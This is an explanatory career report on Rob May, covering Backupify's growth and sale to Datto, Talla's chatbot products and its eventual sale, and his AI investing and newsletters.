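# The career of Rob May, founder of Backupify and Talla and investor in AI startups

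## Backupify, from its founding to the sale to Datto (2008–2014)

Rob May is an American engineer and entrepreneur who has founded several software companies and invested in more than a hundred AI startups. His first venture-backed company, Backupify, copied people's data from online services such as Gmail and stored it separately. He sold it to Datto, a larger backup company, in December 2014 and has worked on AI since 2015. The dates in the table come from *Rob May*, an undated career profile in the style of a LinkedIn page. The name of his investment fund comes from *Rob May, 4x founder with over 100 AI investments*, a podcast interview he gave to Jacobs in early 2025.

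| Years | Role | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 | Co-founder and chief executive | Backupify, cloud backup |
| 2014–2015 | Senior vice president of business development | Datto, the buyer of Backupify |
| 2015–2019 | Co-founder and chief executive | Talla, AI for service and support teams |
| 2016 onward | Co-founder and managing director | HalfCourt Ventures, funds that invest in AI |
| 2019–2021 | General partner | PJC, a venture capital firm |
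| 2021–2022 | Co-founder and chief technology officer | Dianthus, e-commerce |
| 2022–2025 | Founder and chief executive, then executive chairman | BrandGuard, software that checks content against a company's brand rules |
| 2025 onward | Co-founder and chief executive | Neurometric, software for running AI models |

May's career involves several kinds of startup financing. An angel investor puts their own money into very young companies. A venture capital fund pools outside investors' money, which its partners use to buy shares in young companies. Startups sell these shares in rounds. The first substantial round is the seed round, and a smaller one before it is called a pre-seed round. The larger rounds that follow are called Series A, Series B and so on. Founders and investors get money out at the exit, when another company buys the startup or its shares begin trading on a stock market.

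May's interest in AI is older than any of the companies in the table. At the University of Kentucky he joined a programme, open to 15 students a year, that combined an engineering degree with an MBA. In 1998 one of his business teachers set a project on the future of information technology. May came across artificial intelligence in the last chapter of the textbook, and he told Jacobs that he spent the next semester reading AI books at the back of his other classes. After college he went to Florida to design chips for Harris Corporation, including graphics processors for the Comanche military helicopter, according to a Backupify team page.

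In about 2002, while at Harris, May started a graduate degree in AI. He studied symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and logical rules, often in the programming language Lisp, and the computer derives answers from them. Such systems tend to fail on cases their programmers didn't foresee. May found the approach "brittle" and dropped out about halfway through the degree.

He then taught in the University of Louisville's business school, worked in business development for a wireless software startup, and spent five years writing a management blog called Businesspundit, which he sold in early 2008. One of the blog's readers, Charlie O'Donnell, became a friend, supplied the idea for Backupify and later led its first big investment.

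### Copying data from one cloud to another

In late 2008 O'Donnell noticed that a contact's account on the photo site Flickr was missing thousands of pictures. The cause was just an expired credit card, he explained in *In Cloud We Trust*, a 2010 post on his blog This Is Going to Be Big, but by then he had realised that many of his own photos were stored only on Flickr. On 29 December he tweeted that he was copying them to S3, Amazon's online storage service. May had a team of developers in Ukraine build a tool for the job, and on 6 January he emailed to say it worked. O'Donnell wrote in *Congrats to Backupify!* (2014) that May was at first the only person who thought the idea was terrible.

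Over lunch, May pitched a filter for Twitter during basketball games to Vik Chadha, the Louisville entrepreneur who became his co-founder. May mentioned the "online backup thing" only on the way out, but Chadha called about it two hours later, according to a company blog post (Backupify, 2014). The service launched in March 2009 under the name Lifestreambackup.

The need for Backupify's service was debatable. Large providers guard well against broken hardware, and even a favourable review, BetaNews' *Backupify is a reliable cost-effective cloud backup solution for Google Apps* (2012), granted that readers would struggle to find cases of Google or Microsoft losing customers' data. But in 2011 a Gmail bug temporarily deleted the email of around 150,000 users, and Gallagher Law Library's *Preserving Your Online Data* (2011) cited the incident as a reason to keep backups.

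The bigger danger is that customers delete their own data. A provider's spare copies protect against disk failure, but they are updated to match the account, so anything the owner deletes is eventually deleted from every copy. Human error was the leading cause of data loss in Google Apps, Google's suite of email and office software for organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Backupify*. Other programs with access to an account can also delete data. The Daily Herald reported that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak lost a Google calendar when a calendar program on his Mac, which he had set to sync with Google, deleted it.

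Cloud-to-cloud backup deals with this by keeping a second copy under someone else's control. The customer first gives permission, which in the early days meant either approving the backup service on the site in question or handing over a username and password, as gHacks' *Lifestream Backup* described. The second method required a lot of trust in a tiny startup. Backupify's servers then connected to each account on a schedule, usually once a day, and fetched the messages, documents and pictures through the provider's API, the interface through which one program requests data from another. O'Donnell thought this much better than downloading everything to a desktop computer, because downloaded photos would lose their tags, comments and groupings.

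Backupify stored the copies in Amazon S3, separate from the service they came from. It had no delete function, so an email erased in Gmail survived in the archive. The company later turned on versioning in S3, which keeps the older copy of a file when the file changes. However, anything a person created and deleted between two scheduled copies never reached the archive. After a loss, the customer could search the archive and restore a single item or a user's whole account, or download the data. SecurityWeek put the price at about $3 per user.

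### December 2009 and the seed round

By the end of its first year, Backupify was close to shutting down, May told the journalist Jason Hiner some fifteen years later on the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations*. The company had about 2,000 users, most of them on free accounts and a handful paying around $30 a month. Venture capitalists had turned May down because they thought the cloud was too insecure for people to move their data there. He had told his few investors that he expected to close the company, and he was spending about a fifth of his time emailing journalists.

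May reached Hiner, one of the journalists, through Todd Earwood, a fellow founder who later became a partner in May's fund. All three were part of Louisville's small technology scene. May and Hiner had lunch, and Hiner wrote an article in the slow weeks before Christmas. Techmeme, a technology news aggregator, picked it up, and by May's account 10,000 people signed up the next day.

The company's 2014 blog post also gives the figure of 10,000 but has a slightly different starting point, 3,000 users. On 22 December The Next Web's *Backupify goes free* (2009) reported that the company had dropped its monthly fee of $14.95 and would give a free account for life to anyone who joined before 31 January. The Next Web credited the news to ZDNet, which may be where Hiner's article ran. The people who signed up that week were therefore almost certainly joining a service that had just become free, which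 neither man mentioned in the interview. The article clearly got investors' attention, but the surge was very weak evidence that people would pay for backup.

Jason Calacanis, an internet entrepreneur and angel investor, was one of the people who noticed, and he phoned May just after Christmas. Investors were arguing at the time about angel groups that charged founders a fee to pitch, and Calacanis was starting a free alternative called Open Angel Forum. At each event, 15 to 20 active angels ate dinner together, five companies presented for ten minutes each, and every founder then got a list of the angels who wanted a meeting. Ticket sales to lawyers and other service providers paid for the dinner.

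May replied that applications had closed. Officially, they had. Calacanis (2009) had announced in *Open Angel Forum update* on 27 December that more than 50 companies had applied for the five places and that the event was full, but he wanted May there anyway. On 14 January 2010 May pitched in Los Angeles to about 20 angels, including Ron Conway, Chris Sacca and Shervin Pishevar. Cohen (2010), an investor who had flown in for the evening, recalled in *Open Angel Forum Colorado bound* that a founder, he thought Backupify's, drank from his beer mid-pitch.

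In May's telling, the company arrived with no money and "left with a seed round". FinSMEs' *Backupify closes 900000 seed round* (2010) reported the $900,000 round in mid-February. Calacanis and Sacca both took part, which fits his story, but the venture firm First Round Capital led the round, and O'Donnell handled the deal there. He had known May for about five years, and they had been discussing the company's future since around the time he joined the firm. May remembers First Round's Josh Kopelman being in the room in Los Angeles too, so the pitch may have helped with the lead investor. Still, O'Donnell's side of the story makes the evening look less like a rescue by strangers.

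### Cambridge, and customers who paid

After raising the money, Backupify nearly lost its customers' data. It paid Amazon for storage using a debit card with a $3,000 daily limit, and when the bill exceeded that, the bank declined the charge. Amazon's warnings went to an old email address that the staff had mostly stopped checking. Amazon eventually telephoned and gave the company a few days to pay. The bank could not lift the limit in time, but American Express issued a card within hours.

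In 2010 Backupify moved its headquarters from Louisville to Harvard Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts, into an office directly below one of its investors, General Catalyst. It had a staff of about ten, three in the Boston area and the rest in Kentucky and Ukraine, according to Xconomy's *Backupify Moves to Boston, Shifts Focus to Help Businesses Manage Google Apps*. May split his time between Louisville and Cambridge.

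Backupify's customers were also changing. The company had dropped its original name after noticing that nearly all its paying customers were businesses, and that businesses did not know what a "lifestream" was. In 2010 it released a version for companies using Google Apps, after about 70 of them had tested it, and sold it through consultants who already advised those companies on software. It then added backup for Salesforce, the online system in which sales teams keep customer records. By July 2012, more than 30 customers had over 1,000 employees each.

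Backupify's growth figures are hard to compare because some count users and others count paid seats. *Backupify Adds Cloud Backup Service, Many Customers* (Preimesberger, 2011) reported a rise from 30,000 users to more than 122,000 during 2010, when the service was still mostly free. At the end of 2011 the company had only about 20,000 paid business seats, meaning individual employees' accounts, and it reached that target thanks to a deal for 3,200 seats in late December. It passed one million paid seats in July 2014. By then existing customers were adding more business than departing ones took away, whereas in 2010 the company had been losing about 4% a month. Paid seats are the better measure of whether May had a business, and by that measure its real growth came in 2013 and 2014.

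Until then, Backupify had trouble raising money. O'Donnell recalled that the company was probably too early and that its Amazon bills grew faster than its customer base. The Series A looked difficult until Rich Levandov of Avalon Ventures met May at a conference and decided to invest. O'Donnell thought the prospects for later rounds would have been bleak without Levandov.

The career profile puts the total raised at $22,525,000, and the separate reports add up to exactly that:

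- Wellfound's *Backupify Funding Rounds, Valuation & Investors* lists a first $125,000, before the $900,000 seed round. FinSMEs named the early angels, who included Dharmesh Shah of the software company HubSpot and Chadha himself.
- The Series A brought $4.5 million, led by Avalon and General Catalyst, as Gregory Huang of the news site Xconomy reported.
- Avalon also led the Series B of $5 million, according to Xconomy's *Backupify Brings in $5M Series B*.
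- The Series C of July 2012 brought $9 million. Backupify (2012) announced that the security software company Symantec had joined its existing investors, and gave a running total of $19.5 million.
- The last $3 million, in January 2014, was debt, as recorded in Xconomy's *Backupify Obtains $3,000,000 New Financing* (2014).

So investors put in about $19.5 million and the company borrowed the rest, although it described $22 million "in venture capital" in a blog post that July.

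May had turned down buyers by 2012. In *Backupify Brings In $9M More from Symantec & VCs, Fends Off Acquirers*, Huang guessed that his price was too high and that he was holding out for more than $100 million. At the time, May was organising the company to reach $10 million in yearly revenue.

### The sale to Datto

On 11 December 2014 Datto, a company in Norwalk, Connecticut, announced that it had bought Backupify for an undisclosed price. Datto's main business was hybrid backup, in which a device at the customer's office keeps one copy of the data and sends another to Datto's cloud. It sold this through resellers who manage computers for smaller firms. Datto's founder, Austin McChord, explained the purchase in CRN's *Datto Acquires Backupify, Adds SaaS-Focused Data Protection*. He said Datto had no real presence in backup for software as a service (SaaS), meaning programs such as Salesforce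 that run on the provider's computers and are used over the internet. He also said Backupify brought customers and resellers that Datto did not have.

Backupify had its own reasons for the deal. McChord told CRN that Backupify was neither profitable nor bringing in more cash than it spent, because it had put growth first. In *Protecting Your Data Layer*, a post by DeWolf on the company's blog, Backupify's head of engineering, David Block, conceded that cloud-to-cloud backup would not replace office backup for at least the next few years and that customers wanted both from one supplier. The post traced the deal to partnership talks that Datto had opened earlier in the year. The two companies were also linked through General Catalyst, which had backed Backupify since the seed round and whose managing director Steve Herrod sat on Datto's board.

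Sources disagree about Backupify's size at the sale. *Backupify 2014* (DeWolf, 2014) listed 1.5 million users, over 4 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and 24 million restored files. Datto's press release (2014) listed more than 2 million business customers for Backupify, but nearly 2 million for the two companies combined, along with 8,000 resellers and over 100 petabytes of data. Datto's two customer numbers cannot both be right, and DeWolf's figure is more believable because it fits the million paid seats of July.

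May wrote to customers that most acquired technology "gets neglected, falls behind, or worse, gets shut down", and that none of this would happen to Backupify. His email, quoted in Neowin's *Datto acquires Backupify in cloud backup consolidation*, said the plan was to double its engineering team. There seems to be no published headcount to show whether Datto did. The product survived. Datto renamed it Datto Backupify and planned to eventually sell it only through resellers (Kobialka, 2014, *Datto Buys Cloud BDR Solutions Provider Backupify*). A decade later, the British reseller Netpremacy was offering it to public bodies through a UK government catalogue for £3 per user a month. That version backs up Microsoft 365 accounts three times a day. At the time of the sale, May had told CRN that support for Microsoft's office suite was still to come.

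The investors' return on their $19.5 million is unknown without the sale price. O'Donnell called the result "a solid exit". In 2025, May counted one very good exit in his career, two mediocre ones and a failure. He did not name the companies, but Backupify is very likely the very good exit.

He stayed at Datto into 2015 as senior vice president of business development, working on the merger of the two companies and on relations with partner software firms. He was 38 when he sold Backupify and expected to retire after another five to seven years of work. He considered working in blockchain, internet-connected devices, workplace messaging and AI, and returned to AI, which he had dropped at Harris.

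## Talla and the attempt to automate workplace support (2015–2021)

May left Datto in June 2015. He expected internet-connected devices to spread but ruled them out because he had no idea what to build. He read the early Bitcoin papers and couldn't see what a blockchain was useful for. That left workplace messaging and AI, and he told Jacobs that he picked messaging.

May and a friend set out to build something better than Slack, then a new workplace chat program. They wanted software that would work out what each conversation was about and sort the user's inbox by topic. But people often change the subject of a thread without starting a new one. Someone might send a message for one reason, and the recipient might reply and copy in a colleague for another. The right place for the thread kept changing, so the sorting didn't work.

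At about the same time, May read a Google paper on word vectors, which convinced him that computers would soon handle language much better. The paper was already two years old, though he remembers it as new. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described a way to turn words into numbers that reflect how people use them, with little computation.

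### Arithmetic with words

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Many earlier programs treated words as entries in a numbered list, in which "France" was no closer to "Italy" than to "carburettor". Mikolov and colleagues instead trained a simple model to predict a word from its neighbours in a text, or the neighbours from the word, adjusting the numbers to improve the predictions. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The model could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

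Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and few of them have an obvious meaning. But suppose there were only two, royalty and maleness, with these invented values:

| Word | Royalty | Maleness |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| man | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| woman | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| queen | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Subtracting "man" from "king" gives (0.8, −0.1), which is roughly royalty without the maleness. Adding "woman" gives (1.0, −0.8), which is close to "queen" at (0.9, −0.9). The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Here it is 0.99 for "queen", 0.82 for "woman" and 0.23 for "king".

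The invented numbers make the method look better than it is. In real vectors, "man" and "woman" are close together, so swapping one for the other barely moves "king", and the nearest word is often "king" itself. Mikolov and colleagues excluded the words in the question from the search. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) allowed those words as answers, and accuracy on the original test questions fell from 74% to 21%. The vectors still contain a real pattern. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) notes that an analogy survives even if researchers remove from the training text all the word pairs that express it.

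Word vectors cannot write an answer from a manual. Adding them produces a position, and the most a program can do with it is look up the nearest word. Adding vectors also ignores word order and small words such as "not" and "unless", which a rule about parental leave depends on. A second Google paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), pointed out that word vectors also miss idioms, whose meaning is more than the sum of their words. Vectors can help a program recognize that "When do we get paid?" and "What day is payday?" are nearly the same question.

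In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had won an image-recognition contest using a new method, training on graphics chips. May bet that software for language would make a similar leap within two years. He now says he was off by about three years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, but it took several more years to produce software that could do what he wanted.

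### From personnel questions to customer support

May's co-founder at Talla was Byron Galbraith, who had just finished a doctorate in cognitive and neural systems at Boston University and later became an AI partner at May's fund. They met through Max Versace, the head of the AI company Neurala, and started work in autumn 2015, according to Xconomy's *Talla Sells Virtual Assistants for the Workplace as A.I. Startups Focus*. May predicted that within a decade every knowledge worker would have a virtual assistant and would mostly communicate with it by text. He wanted to use companies' private data because Google, Facebook and Amazon could beat a startup at anything that relied on public data.

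Backupify's sale gave investors good reason to back May again. Xconomy's *A.I. Startup Talla Tracks Down $4M From Avalon, Others* put the price at about $90 million, and Talla's filing for a 2021 share offering put it above $100 million. Talla raised $600,000 from angel investors in 2015 and a $3.5 million seed round in February 2016. Avalon Ventures, Calacanis and O'Donnell, who had all backed Backupify, took part in the seed round. Xconomy's *Talla Gets $8.3M, Led by Glasswing, to Build Chatbots for Enterprises* reported that the June 2017 Series A, led by Glasswing Ventures, raised $8.3 million and brought Talla's total funding to $12.3 million.

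Talla kept changing its product. In early 2016 it was testing a recruiting assistant that worked inside Slack and HipChat, a similar program. The assistant could compile a dossier on a job candidate, suggest interview questions and answer simple questions from employees. If someone asked what a dental visit would cost, it first asked whether the visit was for a routine cleaning.

By August the public version was a much simpler bot that kept to-do lists, and about 600 companies had added it to Slack. MIT Technology Review's *The HR Person at Your Next Job May Actually Be a Bot* (2016) reported that a neural network decided whether a message was a question or a command, while word vectors helped it interpret unfamiliar wording. May said the bot was about 97% accurate on commands it should be able to carry out. To-do lists are an easy case, though. Noah Smith, who studies language software at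 the University of Washington, thought a personnel bot was worth trying but that a comprehensive one would be difficult because the language is so complex.

That December Talla released software that sent announcements, guided new employees and ran surveys for personnel departments. It was free for up to 50 users, and paid plans started at $899 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Talla launches a workflow automation chatbot for HR teams* (2016). By June 2017 Talla was selling a service desk that answered employees' personnel and IT questions. More than 2,000 companies were using or testing its software, but the vast majority weren't paying.

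May told VentureBeat that once a company had answered a question, Talla should know the answer from then on (*Talla raises $8.3 million to make its HR bot a better listener*). To do that, the software had to recognise the same question in different words. *Talla at SemEval-2017 Task 3* (Galbraith, Pratap and Shank, 2017) describes the company's entry in a research contest on this problem, which used questions from an online forum. The program compared the grammar and meaning of pairs of questions, ranked the candidates by similarity and judged which were paraphrases. It scored a respectable 45.7% on a measure that rewards putting the right matches near the top of the list, where the best possible score was 67.0%.

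Most chatbots at the time relied on scripts. A developer listed the questions people were likely to ask, supplied several wordings of each, and wrote the replies. Google's Dialogflow and IBM's Watson offered tools for building such bots, and Talla's pitch deck listed both among the alternatives to its product. A scripted bot is predictable, but it fails on questions its developer left out, much like the symbolic AI that May had given up on at Harris. Talla instead aimed to find answers in a company's existing Word files, PDFs and web pages.

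Talla's software needed a lot of human help. In SalesTech Star's *SalesTech Interview with Rob May, CEO and Co-founder at Talla*, from about 2019, May said that customers added special structure to their documents so that Talla's models could process them. He warned that AI software needed "a lot of hand holding" on its first day.

He also said he had dropped the service desk because suppliers in that market charged for each help-desk worker, and Talla's product reduced the number of workers a customer needed. He tried charging mid-sized companies $99 a month, but building a large business at that price would have taken too long. While working on the service desk, the team had found ways to get users to label data as they worked. It built these into a knowledge base, a searchable store of company information, and then added functions for customer-support teams. May told Jacobs in 2025 that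 the idea behind Talla was a customer-support bot without scripts. That describes what the company eventually built, since he said in the earlier interview that it had initially avoided customer support because of the competition.

Talla advertised that it could automate 90% of support questions, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. May said that SAP Concur, which makes software for business expenses, could automate answers to more than 90% of its tickets. But the SAP Concur manager he quoted said that employees who looked things up in Talla got the right response over 90% of the time. The pitch deck made the same 90% claim for Toast, a restaurant-software company, yet the time Toast's staff spent on each inquiry fell by only 10%, and each answered 25% more tickets a week. If Talla had automated 90% of the questions, the gains should have been far larger. It was probably a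 good search tool for support staff, and Toast estimated that it saved $2 million a year.

### BotChain

In September 2017 Talla also launched BotChain, a project based on blockchain, a technology May had seen no use for in 2015. A blockchain is a record copied across many computers so that no single owner can quietly change it. BotChain was to be a public registry of software bots, where people and other bots could check who owned a bot before trusting it.

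Talla's *Leading Artificial Intelligence Startup Announces Further Innovation* described how BotChain would audit bots. Each time a bot acted, BotChain would create a digital certificate and store it on the blockchain. Companies with the decryption keys could later inspect the certificates to see what the bot had done. May argued in CoinJournal's *New blockchain platform BotChain aims to install trust in the emerging bot* that companies would register their bots more readily if no single firm owned the registry. ChannelE2E's list of early partners gives this some support, since it included Polly, which worked on similar problems to Talla's.

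However, a fraudster could choose not to register. The registry would have protected people only if they refused to deal with unregistered bots, which they had no reason to do until nearly every honest company had joined. The certificates were limited too, because a log of a bot's actions doesn't explain why the bot chose them. Software Engineering Daily's *Botchain with Rob May* (2018) nevertheless presented the project as a remedy for machine-learning systems whose workings are hidden.

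Talla planned to fund BotChain by selling digital tokens. Bitcoin Magazine reported a supply of 30 million tokens at an initial price of $5 each, which would value the full supply at $150 million, with sales to start in early 2018. May later told International Business Times that about $20 million of tokens were available and that selling them would probably take until the middle of the following year. The only token financing listed in Talla's 2021 filing is $407,035 from June 2018, for warrants that gave investors the right to buy tokens.

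A first application went live on the Ethereum blockchain in May 2018, and the team planned to add the identity and audit services in November of that year. There is no sign that it released them. By 2021 Talla was describing its business to investors without mentioning BotChain.

### A sale for a third of the money

May stepped down as chief executive in November 2019 and became executive chair. Frank Speiser, previously president of the social media company SocialFlow, replaced him. That month May also became a general partner at PJC, a venture firm that had invested in Talla's Series A and by 2021 held a quarter of Talla's voting power.

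Speiser took over a company with very little revenue. Talla brought in $315,304 in 2019 and had an operating loss of $4.4 million. In 2020 revenue rose 28% to $404,511, and operating costs fell to about $2.7 million. At the end of that year Talla had $613,300 in cash, enough to last less than four months at the rate of about $180,000 a month it was using up. It also owed Silicon Valley Bank $1.2 million.

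The price of Talla's shares shows how far investors' expectations fell:

| Date | Money raised | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016, seed | $3.5 million, plus the earlier $600,000 | $0.63 |
| June 2017, Series A | $8.3 million | $0.64 |
| October 2018 to January 2019 | $3.3 million | $0.69 |
| January 2020 | $1.25 million | $0.16 |
| 2021, crowdfunding | at least $176,000 | $0.17 |

In its 2021 crowdfunding, Talla offered the public up to $1.07 million of shares at a valuation of $19.79 million. It warned buyers that it had set the price arbitrarily. Crowdability's *VC-Backed Artificial Intelligence Platform*, a promotional profile, showed that Talla had raised $176,000.

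F4 Fund's *HalfCourt Capital* names Talla's eventual buyer as Seva, whose software found answers for customer-support staff. Neither company seems to have published a date or a price. May puts the price at about a third of the money Talla raised. Press reports give $12.3 million raised, but that leaves out everything after 2017. The full total was around $17 million, so the price was probably between $5 million and $6 million. At that price, the crowdfunding investors very likely got nothing, because they held common stock and Talla's lenders and preferred stockholders had to be paid first.

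### Computing power, old systems and pricing

May told Jacobs that Talla failed for two reasons. It needed about a thousand times more computing power and data than it had, but he had thought the problem was a shortage of labelled data. Large companies also kept their information in old on-premises systems, some of which Talla's staff had never heard of, so each customer needed custom work that was hard to turn into a product.

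Labelled data consists of examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as a customer's question paired with the paragraph that answers it. May did bet on this kind of data. In the SalesTech Star interview, he described Talla's whole approach as turning business processes into sources of it. He is right that large language models, which take a different approach, eventually solved the problem. They first learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of ordinary text, which nobody has to label. A company can then give the model a passage from its manual along with a customer's question, and the model writes an answer. By January 2026 Talkative, a British supplier of support software, was selling a system built on generative models and its customers' own information, which is close to what May had wanted to build.

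It is less clear that knowing this in 2016 would have saved Talla. It raised $17 million in total and couldn't have bought a thousand times more computing power. Its best option would have been to keep costs low until it could use someone else's model. Some support-software firms lasted long enough to do this. Capacity reports more than 20,000 customers and has bought Lang.ai, which makes analytics tools based on language models, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Capacity Acquires Lang.ai, Adding Agentic AI Analytics to Its Support Automation Platform*. Others sold early, as Talla did. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase bought Agara, an AI support startup, in November 2021, according to Gkritsi's *Coinbase Acquires AI Customer Support Startup Agara* (2021). Seva itself was later bought by Bloomfire, which wanted its conversational AI.

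May's explanation, a lack of computing power, is also hard to reconcile with Talla's advertised claim that its software was answering 90% of questions correctly in 2019. Either that figure was inflated or the technology wasn't the main obstacle to sales.

The trouble with old systems is easier to believe, although May told interviewers at the time that Talla was "very fast and very easy" to set up. Its customers included the insurers John Hancock and Mutual of Omaha, and insurers often run old software. Talla's revenue also left little room for custom work. Crowdability's profile listed more than 30 clients, who can have paid at most about $13,000 each on average in 2020. The same profile gave an average deal size of $80,000, but 30 clients at that price would have brought in $2.4 million a year. Better language models wouldn't have solved the problem of old systems, since a model needs access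 to a customer's information to answer from it.

Pricing, which May didn't mention to Jacobs, probably hurt Talla as much as either of the reasons he gave. Talla spent its first few years on products that it gave away or couldn't price profitably, then had to start again with a new product for customer support. Backupify had also begun with thousands of free users, but when it turned to businesses, it could sell them essentially the same service.

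## Investing in AI startups and writing about AI

May began buying small stakes in AI startups in about 2015, the year he co-founded Talla. By December 2016 he had made about 15 angel investments, ten of them in AI, according to *Investor and CEO Rob May talks Artificial Intelligence with Gigaom* (Reese, 2016). He wanted founders who could get through setbacks, and companies with a creative plan for collecting data even if they had none yet. He avoided products that Google, Facebook or Amazon seemed likely to build soon. He cared less about the risk of losing money on a deal than about how large the company could become if he was right. An investor can lose only the amount invested, but can get back fifty times that from a very successful startup.

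### HalfCourt's funds

In 2016, May and Todd Earwood, the friend who had put him in touch with Hiner, founded HalfCourt Ventures, also called HalfCourt Capital. Its first fund had $3 million. NFX's *Investing Profile* lists May's preferred investment as $100,000, and the fund could make 30 investments of that size. This is consistent with ONE's *Half Court VC*, an entry in a Spanish startup database, which describes a seed fund with more than 30 investments.

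In early 2025 May told Jacobs that the first fund would probably return five or six times its investors' money, net of the managers' fees and share of the profits. The investors put in $3 million, so they would get back $15–18 million. If the managers take the customary 20% of profits, the fund has to sell its shares for about $18–22 million in all. For investors who wait ten years, a return of five or six times their money works out to 17–20% a year.

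That would be an excellent result, but this was May's own estimate, and the fund still had a couple of companies to sell. One sale can greatly change the multiple of a fund this small. A $100,000 stake sold for 50 times its cost would bring in $5 million, more than the whole fund started with.

Counts of May's investments differ mostly because they come from different dates. By his own count, he had made 74 early-stage investments before he joined PJC in late 2019. AngelList gave his total as over 90 AI companies while he was at PJC, and by 2025 he was claiming more than 100. These totals probably combine his own investments with those of the funds he worked for. Databases list fewer, which isn't surprising because small stakes often go unannounced. NFX lists 59 investments for May, and ONE's country figures add up to 68 companies for HalfCourt.

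Sources differ on how many funds HalfCourt has had. May told Jacobs that the firm was on its fourth. F4 Fund counts three, and Private Equity International's *Half Court Ventures* lists two closed funds and another that opened in January 2025. May might have been counting a small fund that is missing from the databases.

HalfCourt's investments include Root AI, which made farm robots. AppHarvest, which grew vegetables in huge greenhouses in Kentucky, bought Root AI in April 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Any Root AI investor who took AppHarvest shares as payment and kept them would have lost nearly all of that payment, so a fund may have earned very little from a sale it lists as an exit.

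HalfCourt invested more recently in Jozu, which makes software for managing the AI models a company runs. It led Jozu's $4 million seed round in May 2025, according to F4 Fund. StartupIntros lists the same amount and co-investors, including Mozilla Ventures and AlleyCorp. A lead investor negotiates the price and usually contributes the most money, which is a bigger commitment than the $100,000 investments May made as an angel.

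May was most excited by Mythic, a chip designer, although he didn't say whether he had invested in it. At a dinner in early 2016, its head, Mike Henry, told him about Mythic's plan to run neural networks on analog circuits. May said it was impossible, but Henry won him over with the details. A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by stored numbers and adds up the results. A digital chip does this one operation after another on ones and zeros. An analog chip can set each stored number as an electrical resistance and apply the input as a voltage. The resulting current is the product, and currents that meet on a wire add together.

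May later told Turchin (2022), host of the podcast *AI and the Future of Work*, that such a chip could put the power of a server's graphics card into a $30 package. He said he didn't know the current specifications and was more interested in what engineers would invent once they had trained on these chips for five or more years.

### PJC, and why he left

On 2 December 2019, PJC (2019) announced May as a general partner responsible for AI, hardware and business software. PJC knew him well because it had invested in Talla. Xconomy reported that Pillar, another Boston firm, had also invested in Talla. New North Ventures lists May as a former venture partner at Pillar, a role that is usually part-time.

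Earwood joined PJC as an operating partner. He and May also ran a syndicate on AngelList with a third investor, Will Murphy, an arrangement that lets outside investors join a lead investor's deals. They said they looked at more than 1,000 AI deals a year and aimed to invest in 35–50 of them. The syndicate's page listed May and Earwood as "former" founding partners of HalfCourt, so the firm was probably inactive until they returned to it.

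May has given two accounts of why he left PJC. In January 2022 he told Turchin that he had expected to finish his career there, but his research into online shopping had given him an idea for a company he couldn't resist. PJC was the company's first investor, and he stayed on as a part-time venture partner. He was much less cheerful about the job when he later spoke to Hiner in *How do you make AI inference affordable enough to deliver real ROI*. He said he loved hearing ideas and picking winners, but the job also involved financial analysis, legal work and reports to the fund's own investors. Young companies kept needing the same help, mostly introductions to other venture capitalists. He could spend three months on research and have nothing to show except a list of companies he had turned down. He added that investors have to wait six to eight years to find out whether they are any good.

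The accounts are compatible, though he had a reason to be polite in 2022 because PJC had invested in his new company. He now invests part-time and advises a hedge fund on AI. One thing he prefers about public companies is that far more information is available about them.

### The newsletters

May started a weekly newsletter called Technically Sentient in late 2015. Each issue collected links to the week's AI news and added a short essay, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Technically Sentient with Rob May* (2017). He told Reese that he wanted to rebrand himself because people knew him for backup software. The newsletter also kept him in touch with thousands of people, and entrepreneurs who read it offered him deals. It had almost 7,000 subscribers by December 2016.

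Around then May moved his newsletter to Inside.com, the newsletter company run by Calacanis, who had introduced him to Backupify's early investors. Calacanis, posting as jason, promoted the move in the Product Hunt thread *Technically Sentient*. In the same thread May mentioned recent essays on whether the US government should break up Google and Facebook, and on whether companies would one day buy insurance against biased algorithms. The newsletter became Inside AI, and AngelList later put its readership at over 30,000.

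May publishes his current newsletter, Investing in AI, on Substack, where it has a little over 3,000 subscribers by F4 Fund's count. Reletter's *Investing In AI* listed 75 issues by about March 2025. The newsletter is free, but in one issue May asked readers to send deals to HalfCourt or customers to his new company, Neurometric, in return. He is open about these interests, and his market forecasts are best read with them in mind.

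In 2022 he also co-founded the AI Innovators Community, a non-profit that holds events in Boston and New York, with Abhi Yadav.

### What he would and wouldn't fund

In December 2024 May wrote about a kind of business he had come to like, the "focused automated extension marketplace". In many AI products a person checks every output, which catches mistakes and produces training data but limits how much work the product can do. In *Investment Thesis*, May (2024) proposed using an expert once instead. His example was Screens, whose software checks legal documents. A lawyer writes a set of criteria for, say, reviewing customer contracts before a merger, and other users can then run those criteria on their own contracts without the lawyer.

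May wanted such a business to have thousands of possible extensions, each hard enough to write that doing it well once was valuable, and he wanted AI to do much of the remaining work. He thought competitors would find these companies hard to attack because no single extension brings in enough business to be worth copying. The model was Zapier, which connects other companies' programs and lets users build and share their own automations.

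Only weeks later, May gave Jacobs a good argument against his own thesis. He said Zapier was hard to unseat because its connections had taken years to write, but that AI would eventually let a rival produce 10,000 of them in days. If so, thousands of small extensions would not protect a company from competitors. The lawyer's knowledge of what to look for might still be scarce, but May also told Jacobs that expertise based on knowing many rules would lose value.

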